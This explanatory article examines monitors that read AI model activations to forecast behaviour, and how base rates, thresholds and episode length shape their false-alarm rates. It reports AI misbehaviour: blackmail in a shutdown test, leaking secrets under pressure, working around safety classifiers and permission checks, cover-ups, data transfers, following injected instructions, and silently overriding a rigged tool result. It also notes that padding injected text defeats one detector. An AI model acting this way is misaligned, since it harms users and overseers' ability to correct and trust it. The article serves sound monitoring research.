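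To measure accuracy, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each description's claims about the input text and check them against it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the claims were about 64% correct for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

These figures cover only text the model had already read, and claims about upcoming text could well be less accurate. In the head start, Opus 4.5 was instructed to give expectations about what would come next, so the verbalizer learned to include forecasts as a matter of style. It may supply a plausible continuation even when the activation contains none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn more generally that a verbalizer could infer things the activation does not encode.

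### One description, several forecasts

Their paper prints a full description of the activation at the line break in the carrot couplet, where Opus 4.6 went on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Some of its claims are easy to check:

| Claim in the description | Result |
|---|---|
| The verse is likely to be about a rabbit | Correct |
| The line may end in "rabbit" | Correct |
| The line may end in "habit" | Wrong |
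| The line may be "Because he was a greedy rabbit" | Wrong |
| The text includes a request to fix a poem | Wrong, the prompt contains no such request |

The scoring rule determines whether this description counts as a success. The description offers the endings as alternatives, so an evaluator who accepts any of them would record a correct forecast, while one who scores each ending separately would also record a false alarm.

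The researchers also tested whether the rabbit claims mattered to the output. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and the new rhyme appeared about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The experiment is decent evidence that the model was using a representation of the rhyme, but it can't confirm individual claims, because the edit changed all the related words at once.

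### How the researchers checked their audit findings

Before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the autoencoder to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model began writing in it, and other foreign languages rarely appeared. In one transcript, the word "vodka" might have suggested Russian, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

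The training data is good independent evidence for the cause. But the model switched language in all five transcripts, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, which is how often the descriptions mention Russian when the model goes on to answer in English.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis with dictionary features supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive.

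The paper does count flags on ordinary traffic for a different claim, that the model believes someone is testing it. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

A rule like this needs a very low error rate per description. If 1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

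### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a reader that needs no second language model. It is based on how a small change in an activation would alter the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian describes these effects for one prompt. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

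J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t.

The method reads an activation h by multiplying it by J and converting the result into word scores, as the model does at its last layer. The highest-scoring words are those the activation would make the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts.

The list doesn't show whether or when the model will write a word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high in the list at its middle layers, but the model wrote "8". It had used "spider" as an intermediate step towards the answer.

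The lens can also pick up planned words. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the activation's "fight" component with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

The researchers tested the effect on outputs more widely with 50 factual questions that, like the spider example, require an unwritten intermediate step. Replacing that step with another produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures show that the words often affect the output, but they don't measure how often a word in the list later appears in the text. In a comparison with other lenses, which included rhymes, the researchers took words they already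 knew the model was using and checked whether each lens found them. This measures recall and leaves out all the other words in the list.

### Words in the lens that the model does not write

In other experiments, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about one of 40 unrelated concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence perfectly every time, yet the concept reached the lens's top five at some token in nearly every trial. If each appearance were treated as a prediction that the copied sentence would include the concept, nearly every trial would contain a false positive. The researchers don't make that prediction, and describe the lens as showing what the model is ready to say if the occasion arises.

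The same problem affects forecasts of actions. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down. Just before its reply, the lens listed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". But the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs across six versions of the test, so predicting blackmail from those words would have been a false alarm. The model may still have considered blackmail. When the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that it had recognised a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

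When a model read a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the lens within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. An evaluator who checked only whether those words appeared later in the list would count them as correct forecasts, even though the category alone explains them.

### Scoring a description claim by claim

The work on autoencoders already includes a procedure for extracting and checking claims about earlier text. An evaluator could adapt it to forecasts as follows:

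1. Before reading any descriptions, choose the events and their windows, such as "the second line ends in 'rabbit'" or "the agent deletes a file within five calls". For a lens, also fix the layers, the tokens and how far down the list to look.
2. Split each description into single claims without looking at what the model wrote next. Keep claims about later output separate from claims about earlier text, which can be checked against the prompt, and from claims about the model's state, which may have no observable outcome.
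3. Decide how to score alternatives and words like "likely", and apply the same rule throughout.
4. Have a judge compare each claim with an output, without knowing whether the two come from the same run. Pairing some claims with outputs from other runs shows how often a vague claim fits by chance.
5. Repeat everything on runs where the model has no relevant plan, and report all the claims, not only those that came true.

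The reader's precision is the share of its predictions that come true. To measure a false-positive rate, the evaluator must first choose a set of events, because a free-form description doesn't come with a list of things it did not predict. The false-positive rate for each event is then the share of runs without that event whose descriptions predicted it.

### Runs with nothing planted

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used control runs of this kind to test whether models can report on their own activations. He told a model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials he added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in control trials he added nothing. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of the trials with an added vector. If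 they had also reported a thought in 20% of the control trials, their "yes" answers would not have indicated whether a vector had been added.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model called it an accident. But when he also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model claimed it had intended the word.

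These experiments test a model's reports about itself, not a separate reader that forecasts its output. The equivalent control for a plan reader is a prompt that leads to no relevant plan, and the choice of prompt matters a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues found that target concepts almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt gave no instruction about them, but just mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it. A test of forecasts about deleted files should therefore include prompts that mention deletion without leading to it, such as a rule against deleting anything.

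### Choosing the striking descriptions

Even a careful judge can't correct for someone picking descriptions because they came true. In a hypothetical example, an auditor collects descriptions at 50 tokens in each of 100 transcripts, 5,000 in all. In 200 of these descriptions, the verbalizer predicts that the agent will report a failed test as passed. The agent does this in four transcripts, which contain 20 of the 200 predictions.

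The auditor opens the four transcripts because something went wrong in them, finds the 20 correct predictions and publishes the six most vivid. Judged by those six, the reader looks perfect, but its precision is only 10% (20 of 200 predictions). The 180 false alarms are in transcripts that nobody had a reason to open.

Selecting descriptions this way does little harm when they only suggest a hypothesis that the auditor then tests by other means, as with the language switches. It becomes a problem when readers of the audit use the six examples to judge how reliable the next prediction will be, because they also need to know about the other 194.

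## How base rates decide what share of alarms is false

About three-quarters of the flags from Raghav's probe were false, mainly because so few calls leaked the secret. If leaks were rarer, a larger share of the same probe's flags would be false, and a short formula shows how much larger.

### From two error rates to precision

Suppose a reader scores N calls and a share b of them contain the event. With recall r, it correctly flags r × b × N calls. The other (1 − b) × N calls contain no event, and with a false-positive rate f, it wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

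precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Bayes' theorem gives the share of flags that are correct. For Raghav's probe, the true-positive rate r is about 82%, the false-positive rate f about 5.5% and the base rate b about 2.1%, so that share is 0.0172 / (0.0172 + 0.0538), or 24%. The table changes only b.

| Share of calls with the event | Correct flags per million calls | False flags per million calls | Precision |
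|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 410,000 | 27,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 82,000 | 49,500 | 62% |
| 2.1% | 17,220 | 53,845 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,200 | 54,450 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 820 | 54,945 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82 | 54,995 | 0.15% |

In the lower rows, the number of false flags hardly changes, while the number of correct flags falls in proportion to the base rate. An operator therefore can't estimate a low base rate by counting flags. This probe would flag 5.50% of calls if no calls leaked and 5.51% if one in 10,000 did.

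Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives the same result as odds:

correct flags / false flags = b/(1 − b) × r/f.

The first factor is the odds of the event before the reader's output is known. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, which is about 15 for this probe. At a base rate of 2.1%, the odds rise from 1 to 47 to 15 to 47, or about 1 to 3. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and a flag raises them only to 1 to 671.

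For half the flags to be real, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, r/f, has to equal (1 − b)/b, where b is the base rate. At a base rate of one in 10,000, that ratio is 9,999. With the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, roughly 1/670 of its current value. Raghav's test is too small to measure a rate that low, since one false flag among its 1,787 harmless calls gives a rate of 0.056%. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the probe caught every leak, its precision at that base rate would rise only from 0.15% to 0.18%.

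### The same problem in psychology and computer security

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. When a condition is rare, assuming that nobody has it is already a good rule. A positive test result that overrides this rule adds a correct decision if it is right and removes one if it is wrong, so the test beats the rule only if more than half of its positive results are right.

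By that standard, a reader with an r/f of 15 is worth using only when more than 6.3% of calls contain the event, which is three times the share in Raghav's test. But the standard counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and few operators would accept that when the event is a leaked credential.

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the base-rate argument to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. One of its examples is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

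Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance, and an earlier version of the paper (1999) described this as contrary to what people had thought. The odds form shows why, since raising recall from 82% to 100% multiplies r/f by only 1.2. Any large improvement therefore has to come from a lower false-positive rate.

### Why tests overstate precision

Researchers need many examples of an event to measure recall, so they build tests in which it happens often. The recall they measure may be a fair estimate, but the precision they measure applies only to traffic with the same share of events.

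The agent in Raghav's test leaked the secret in 38 of 89 episodes when its peer pressured it. It never leaked the secret in the control episodes, but the probe flagged 16 of 433 control calls. Suppose that calls made under such pressure are 1% of an agent's work and the rest resemble the control calls. About one call in 4,800 would leak the secret, and about 0.5% of the flags would be correct.

Many published tests have far higher base rates than Raghav's. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were harmful, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

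They then tested several detectors of their own, which read records of an agent's tool calls instead of its activations. One was a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. About half the runs in its test set were attacks, so about 80% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of runs were attacks, 7.6% of its flags would be correct, or about twelve false alarms for each real one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% would be correct.

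*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) has an even higher base rate, because 144 of its 165 test runs were failures. Its detectors reached a precision of 97% to 99%, but flagging every run would have given 87%. The paper warns that no real deployment has such a failure rate. With the false-positive rate set at 10%, as in the paper, even a detector that caught every failure would have a precision of at most 17% if only 2% of runs failed.

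Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a realistic base rate and calculating the precision at that rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict harmful behaviour, does this with the formula above.

### How rare unauthorised actions are in use

To apply the formula to a deployed agent, an operator needs to know how often the event happens in ordinary work. Anthropic has published partial figures. In September 2026, it reported that monitoring of its internal use had caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, in very rare cases, starting other agents with permission checks switched off. These actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

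The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* puts clear attempts to cover up an action at less than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool for early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a previous model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, lists unauthorised data transfers at under 0.0002% of completions. It also reports a much higher rate in a test, where the model behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of coding cases after researchers wrote the start of its response. Destructive behaviour differs from a data transfer, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much a test can raise the rate.

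These figures mainly describe Anthropic's own use of its models, so they are not rates of unauthorised actions in public use. They count only what a monitor caught, so the true rates could be higher. According to the system card, cover-ups may also be more common in settings where the possibility of one is more salient.

A test can also understate the danger, because it can make one kind of act far more common than it is in real use and leave out another entirely. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that the most concerning behaviour in early pilot use appeared in complex internal work and not in its evaluations.

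If an event occurs in one call in 10,000 and a reader performs as well as Raghav's probe, about one flag in 670 is real. If the event occurs in one call in a million, about one flag in 67,000 is real.

### Error rates that change with the traffic

The table assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as the event becomes rarer. In practice, either may rise or fall, because ordinary traffic differs from a test in more than its share of events. Raghav's probe flagged 3.7% of control calls, compared with 5.5% of calls in the episodes where the agent refused under pressure, so calmer traffic produced fewer false alarms per call. But to keep precision constant, the false-positive rate would have to fall about as fast as the base rate, so a drop of a third makes little difference when events become a hundred times rarer.

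More often, published comparisons show error rates getting worse. Some harmless cases are much easier to mistake for the event than others. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that resemble attacks ("hard negatives"). At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

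New tools can have a larger effect. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from their detectors to imitate an agent whose tools had changed. With every name hidden, the false-positive rate of a small recurrent neural network rose from 4.5% to 74%. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision had been 24%. At the new false-positive rate, it would be below 3% even with perfect recall. The network represented all unfamiliar tools with one input that had not appeared in training. When the researchers also hid some names at random during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

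Recall can also fall sharply if an attacker lengthens the planted text that hijacks the agent. Adding 1,200 characters to that text cut the logistic regression's recall from 77% to 3%. The researchers changed only the recorded text, so they don't know whether the longer attacks would still have worked on an agent.

In the worst case, a flag does not change the odds that a run was hijacked. After training on one benchmark, the same regression flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked runs on another, so r/f was about 1. On those runs, a monitor that asks a language model to judge each action, with no training on either benchmark, had an r/f of about 5 with Llama 3.3 70B and 23 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At an attack rate of 2%, those ratios would give a precision of 10% and 32%.

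Monitors that read activations can also produce more false alarms than intended. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-positive rate, but two monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. When events are rare, doubling the false-positive rate roughly halves precision. Precision would vary even more across the scenarios in Raghav's test, where the false-positive rate ranged from 1.9% to 14.3%. With a recall of 82% and a base rate of 2.1%, precision would be 48% at the lowest rate and 11% at the highest.

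The table therefore shows the rough size of the problem but does not predict results for any particular deployment. To make that prediction, an operator has to measure the false-positive rate on the agent's own harmless work.

### What a mostly false flag is still good for

A reader can be useful even if only one flag in 670 is real. At a base rate of one leak in 10,000 calls, the reader flags 5.5% of calls, and these contain 82% of the leaks. Someone who checks flagged calls finds a leak about every 670 checks, whereas someone who picks calls at random needs about 10,000.

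Whether about 670 false alarms per detected leak is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag makes a program search the drafted reply for the secret before sending it, 670 searches per leak may take almost no compute. If it halts the agent, the operator interrupts about 670 harmless calls for every leak stopped. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for break-ins, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The paper recommends designing the response to signals as carefully as the detector.

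Adding a second reader could reduce the share of alarms that are false. If the two readers' errors are independent, their r/f ratios multiply, so two readers as good as Raghav's probe would have a combined ratio of about 220. At a base rate of one in 10,000, precision would rise from 0.15% to about 2%, but recall would fall to 67% because both readers have to flag the call.

Two detectors that use the same input are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Raghav halted an agent only if both the probe and a text monitor or classifier flagged the same call, with thresholds set to stop at most one in twenty refusing episodes. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. A second check is more likely to help if it uses different information, such as the drafted reply.

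An operator can also raise the base rate by running the reader only where the event is possible. Suppose one call in 10,000 leaks a credential, and every leak occurs in the 1% of calls made while the credential is in the agent's context. The base rate among those calls is one in 100, so the probe's precision is 13% instead of 0.15%, provided its false-positive rate is no higher there than elsewhere. Raghav's figure of 24% already reflects a similar restriction, because the test scored only calls made after the agent had read the secret.

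## Where the threshold is set and what is counted

The 5.5% false-positive rate in these calculations depends on the threshold Raghav chose for the probe. It is also a rate per call. An operator who halts an agent at its first flag needs to know the share of episodes that contain at least one flag, which is much larger.

### Fewer false alarms and more misses

Raghav reports results at two thresholds for the same probe on the Qwen3-32B test episodes:

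| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking calls flagged | 31 of 38 (82%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Calls flagged in refusing episodes | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) |
| Flags that were correct | 31 of 129 (24%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Leaking episodes flagged by the time of the leak | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Refusing episodes with at least one flag | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |

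The higher threshold removes 75 of the 77 false flags in refusing episodes, but also 23 of the 31 correct flags. Which threshold is better depends on what a flag triggers.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

If the reader's score is a calibrated probability, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Let p be the probability that the event follows, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the flag is wasted if no event follows. Not flagging it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

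p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is a 0.5 probability that the case is harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The operator should then flag a case even if it is almost certainly harmless, because 1,000 false alarms are no worse than one miss. If a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad as a miss, the operator should flag only cases with a probability above 99.9%.

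The rule assumes that a flag prevents all the harm. If the response to a flag prevents only half of it, a flag saves 500 instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises to 1/501, about 0.2%.

The rule also needs probabilities that are accurate for the traffic the reader will run on, and a probe's raw outputs often are not. Raghav, for instance, gave leaking and non-leaking calls equal weight in training, although leaks were rare. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data in which half the cases contain the event, then run on traffic in which one case in 10,000 does. If nothing else differs, its odds are too high by a factor of 9,999. A case with a true probability of 1/1,001, just below the 0.1% threshold, would get a raw score of about 0.91, so an operator who applied the threshold to raw scores would flag far too many cases.

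Another way to set the threshold is to try many values on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest weighted sum of error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Those probes detect misuse by users rather than a model's plans, but the threshold problem is the same. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the share of missed attacks a weight of 5. The false-positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks got a weight of only 2, because occasional false alarms on those were acceptable.

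These weights may look as if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss, but they apply to rates, and there are far more harmless prompts than attacks. If b is the share of prompts that are attacks, f the false-positive rate and m the share of attacks missed, the expected cost per prompt is

(1 − b) × f × F + b × m × M.

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, weights of 50 and 5 imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

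Operators who cannot quantify the harm of a missed event can instead set a limit on the false-alarm rate and catch as many events as that limit allows. Gao does this with limits of 5% and 10%. The operator then has to choose the denominator for that rate.

### Counting episodes instead of calls

If a reader scores n harmless calls in an episode, and each has an independent chance f of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is

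1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Refusing episodes in Raghav's test had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call independently had a 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of episodes of that length would contain at least one flag (1 − 0.95²³). For episodes with 100 calls, the share would be 99%.

The formula is only a rough guide because calls in the same episode are not independent. Gao points out that if the relationship between calls is unknown, the rate per episode can be anywhere between f and n × f, or 100% if that is smaller. It equals f if every episode with a false flag has all its calls flagged. False flags did cluster in Raghav's test, but this only slightly reduced the share of refusing episodes containing one, from the 69% expected under independence to 59%. Even in the control episodes, where the peer never asked for the secret, 12 of 19 contained a flag, although the probe flagged only 3.7%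 of the calls.

The per-call and per-episode rates also differ for the other model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe on its reasoning flagged 2.4% of calls in refusing episodes, but 7 of the 27 episodes (26%) contained at least one flagged call.

To keep the false-positive rate at 5% per episode over 23 independent calls, the rate per call would have to be about 0.2%. Raghav set the higher threshold in the table by the rate per episode, so that it would halt at most about one refusing episode in twenty. It caught 26% of the leaking episodes. That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3% to 58%, and is probably somewhat too high because Raghav picked the threshold on the test episodes. A threshold that halted up to one refusing episode in ten would have caught 17 of the 38 leaking episodes, or 45%.

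A threshold chosen for short episodes will halt a larger share of long ones. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per call and the calls are independent, about 2% of 23-call episodes contain at least one false flag, but 63% of 1,000-call episodes do. An operator whose agents work on longer tasks than before therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the agents are no more likely to misbehave on any one call.

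### The highest of many token scores

False flags also become more likely within a single call when a probe scores every token and keeps the highest score, because each token adds another chance of error. If tokens were independent, flagging only 1% of harmless 900,000-token inputs would require a false-positive rate of about one in 90 million per token. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the real requirement is less strict, but it still depends heavily on input length.

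Kramár and colleagues measured this on harmless coding prompts padded with software code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They trained the probes and chose the thresholds using short inputs. The first two rows below show results for a linear probe with two ways of combining its token scores. The third row shows results for the probe the researchers selected for further tests.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
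|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

On short harmless prompts, the two linear versions had almost the same false-positive rate. On long ones, taking the maximum raised the rate to 13.6%. Averaging over all tokens avoided this but missed nearly every long attack, because a short malicious request has little effect on the average of several hundred thousand scores. The third version produced few false positives and missed few long attacks, so taking the maximum does not have to cause many false alarms if the scores are good enough.

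Smoothing scores across tokens helps reduce false positives because an isolated high score is more likely to be noise than a run of high scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe to detect harmful exchanges between users and Claude, so their work again concerns misuse rather than planning. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, since a spike at a single token could otherwise flag a whole exchange. They also penalised confident false alarms heavily.

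An operator can account for the number of times scores are checked by setting the threshold from maxima rather than individual scores. For an alarm that halts an episode, the operator records the highest score in each harmless episode and sets the threshold so that 5% of those maxima exceed it. This method doesn't assume that scores are independent, because the maxima already reflect any clustering. But the episodes used to set the threshold must resemble later ones in both length and content.

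### Thresholds that fail on new data

A threshold can also be too low because the operator set it on the probe's training episodes. When Raghav did this, the per-episode threshold flagged 29% of refusing test episodes instead of about 5%. This is probably because training lowers the scores of the harmless calls in the training set, so a threshold that few of them exceed is too low for new calls. Raghav concludes that an operator must set the threshold on harmless episodes that were not used to train the probe.

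How many unseen episodes this takes depends on the target rate. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score found in m harmless episodes. The threshold is too low if all m episodes happen to score below the level that 5% of harmless episodes exceed, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. To keep that probability at or below 5%, the operator needs 59 episodes. Gao gives the general formula,

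m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where α is the target false-positive rate and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a target of 0.1% needs about 3,000 harmless episodes, and a target of 0.01% about 30,000. These have to be independent, so 23 calls from one episode count as one observation, not 23. The formula also says nothing about recall, and the threshold it allows may be too high to catch anything.

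Gao applied this method to four tasks, with quite different results. On ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent works in a web browser, the monitor predicted failed tasks with an AUROC of 0.87. But the method had only 23 independent harmless units for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% target, so it set none. The monitor's false-positive rate was zero because it never raised a flag.

On AgentDojo, the monitor had to predict, for each of ten attempts at a task, whether the agent would follow an injected instruction. Gao counted a false alarm for a task if the monitor flagged any of its harmless attempts, and a detection if it flagged any of its harmful ones. Of the 82 test tasks, 31 had attempts of both kinds and counted towards both rates. The calibration set had 100 tasks with harmless attempts, enough to set thresholds for both the 5% and 10% false-alarm targets. One monitor, which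 averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across single attempts, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 tasks with a harmful attempt. Gao's main activation monitor detected 2 of the 38 at the 5% threshold and 20 at the 10% threshold. At the 10% threshold, however, its actual false-alarm rate was 18.7% (14 of the 75 tasks with a harmless attempt). Gao calculates that a rate this high would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test tasks came from the same distribution. The test tasks therefore probably differed from the calibration tasks, even though the model and the software had not changed.

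Forecasting refusals worked much better. A probe used the activations before the first word of the reply to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. On 762 requests outside the training data, the threshold for a 5% target caught 71% of refusals and flagged 1.8% of the other requests. The threshold for a 10% target caught 77% and flagged 6.4%, so a threshold can carry over to new cases. However, roughly half the requests in this test were refused, and precision would be far lower for a rare event.

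### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a general method for turning a classifier's scores into predictions with a guaranteed error rate. Ashok and May used it as the starting point for a probe that predicts what a model will do and abstains when it is unsure. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Train the probe, and keep n labelled cases that it has not seen.
2. For each of these cases, calculate s = 1 − the probability that the probe gave to what the model actually did. A high s means a bad prediction.
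3. Sort the values of s and choose a cutoff q. For a guarantee of 90% with n = 99, q is the 90th smallest value.
4. For a new case, keep every outcome for which 1 − its probability is at most q.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its value of s is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below q, which would keep the true outcome in the set. This guarantee does not depend on how good the probe is, but a poor probe will often leave several outcomes in the set. For example, if q is 0.7 and the probe gives "refuse" 0.6 and "comply" 0.4, both remain and the operator learns little.

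The guarantee covers all cases together. It doesn't apply separately to the cases in which exactly one outcome remains, which are the ones an operator would act on. An empty set counts as an error because it can't contain the true outcome, so at most about 10% of sets can be empty.

In their experiments, Ashok and May used a different rule. They took the probe's most likely outcome as its prediction and searched for the lowest confidence cutoff above which at least 90% of predictions on the held-out cases were correct. Below the cutoff, the probe abstains and the model writes its response as usual. The rule measures accuracy only among the predictions issued, so it doesn't limit how often the probe abstains.

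That quantity is arguably more useful to an operator, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The search tries many cutoffs on the same held-out data and can pick one that reached 90% by luck, especially when few cases lie above it. The paper's claim of a provable guarantee for its predictions seems too strong for the rule it uses.

Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions, the probe issued a prediction in 37% of cases on average. When tested on whether the model would refuse or decline to answer, it issued predictions for 83% of the prompts in a set of harmful and harmless requests, and for 44% and 15% in two sets of partly unanswerable questions. More than 90% of these predictions matched what the model went on to do. Predicting whether the model would be unsure of its answer was much harder, and the probe issued a prediction in only about 4% of cases.

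In one test, the probe predicted whether the model would follow instructions to answer in JSON. It abstained on every case in one dataset, and its accuracy on the others fell as low as 84%, short of the 90% target. The shortfall could be due to chance or to a difference between the held-out and test cases, but either way, reaching 90% on the held-out cases does not ensure 90% on new ones.

### High accuracy with mostly false flags

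Even a true guarantee of 90% accuracy would not limit false alarms for a rare event. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs contain an unauthorised deletion and that the reader makes a prediction for every run:

| | Deletion follows | No deletion follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reader predicts a deletion | 10 | 80 |
| Reader predicts no deletion | 0 | 910 |

The reader is right in 920 of the 1,000 runs, an accuracy of 92%. It would pass Ashok and May's rule, and it is consistent with the conformal guarantee because its single prediction is the true outcome in more than 90% of runs. But 80 of its 90 flags are false, a precision of 11%, and a reader that never predicted a deletion would also pass.

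Both rules allow this because they count predictions of "deletion" and "no deletion" together, and nearly all the runs are harmless. One remedy is to calibrate on the harmless runs alone, as Gao does, so that the guarantee limits the share of them that the reader flags. With a limit of 1%, the reader would be expected to flag at most about 10 of the 990 harmless runs, so its precision would be about 50% if it still caught every deletion. Another is to require that 90% of flags be correct, but checking that takes many flagged runs, and hence many examples of the rare event.

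### A cheap probe followed by a stronger check

The cost rule assumes that a flag always has the same consequence. Many operators have a middle option between letting a case pass and halting it, which is to send it to a slower and more accurate check. Let K be the cost of a check, F the cost of halting a harmless case and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that the check is always right. Letting the case pass has an expected cost of p × M, halting it costs (1 − p) × F, and checking it costs K. Checking is therefore the cheapest option when

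K/M < p < 1 − K/F.

If an operator assigns a loss of 1 to a check, 100 to a wrongful halt and 1,000 to a miss, and checks are always correct, the operator should check every case where the probability that a halt is warranted is between 0.1% and 99%. Real checks make mistakes, which narrows this range.

Kramár and colleagues built a classifier of this form for Gemini. A probe on Gemini's activations scores every prompt. Prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared.

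Cunningham and colleagues use a single threshold for escalation. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange, and any exchange that scores above the threshold goes to a separate classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged would therefore not have been refused.

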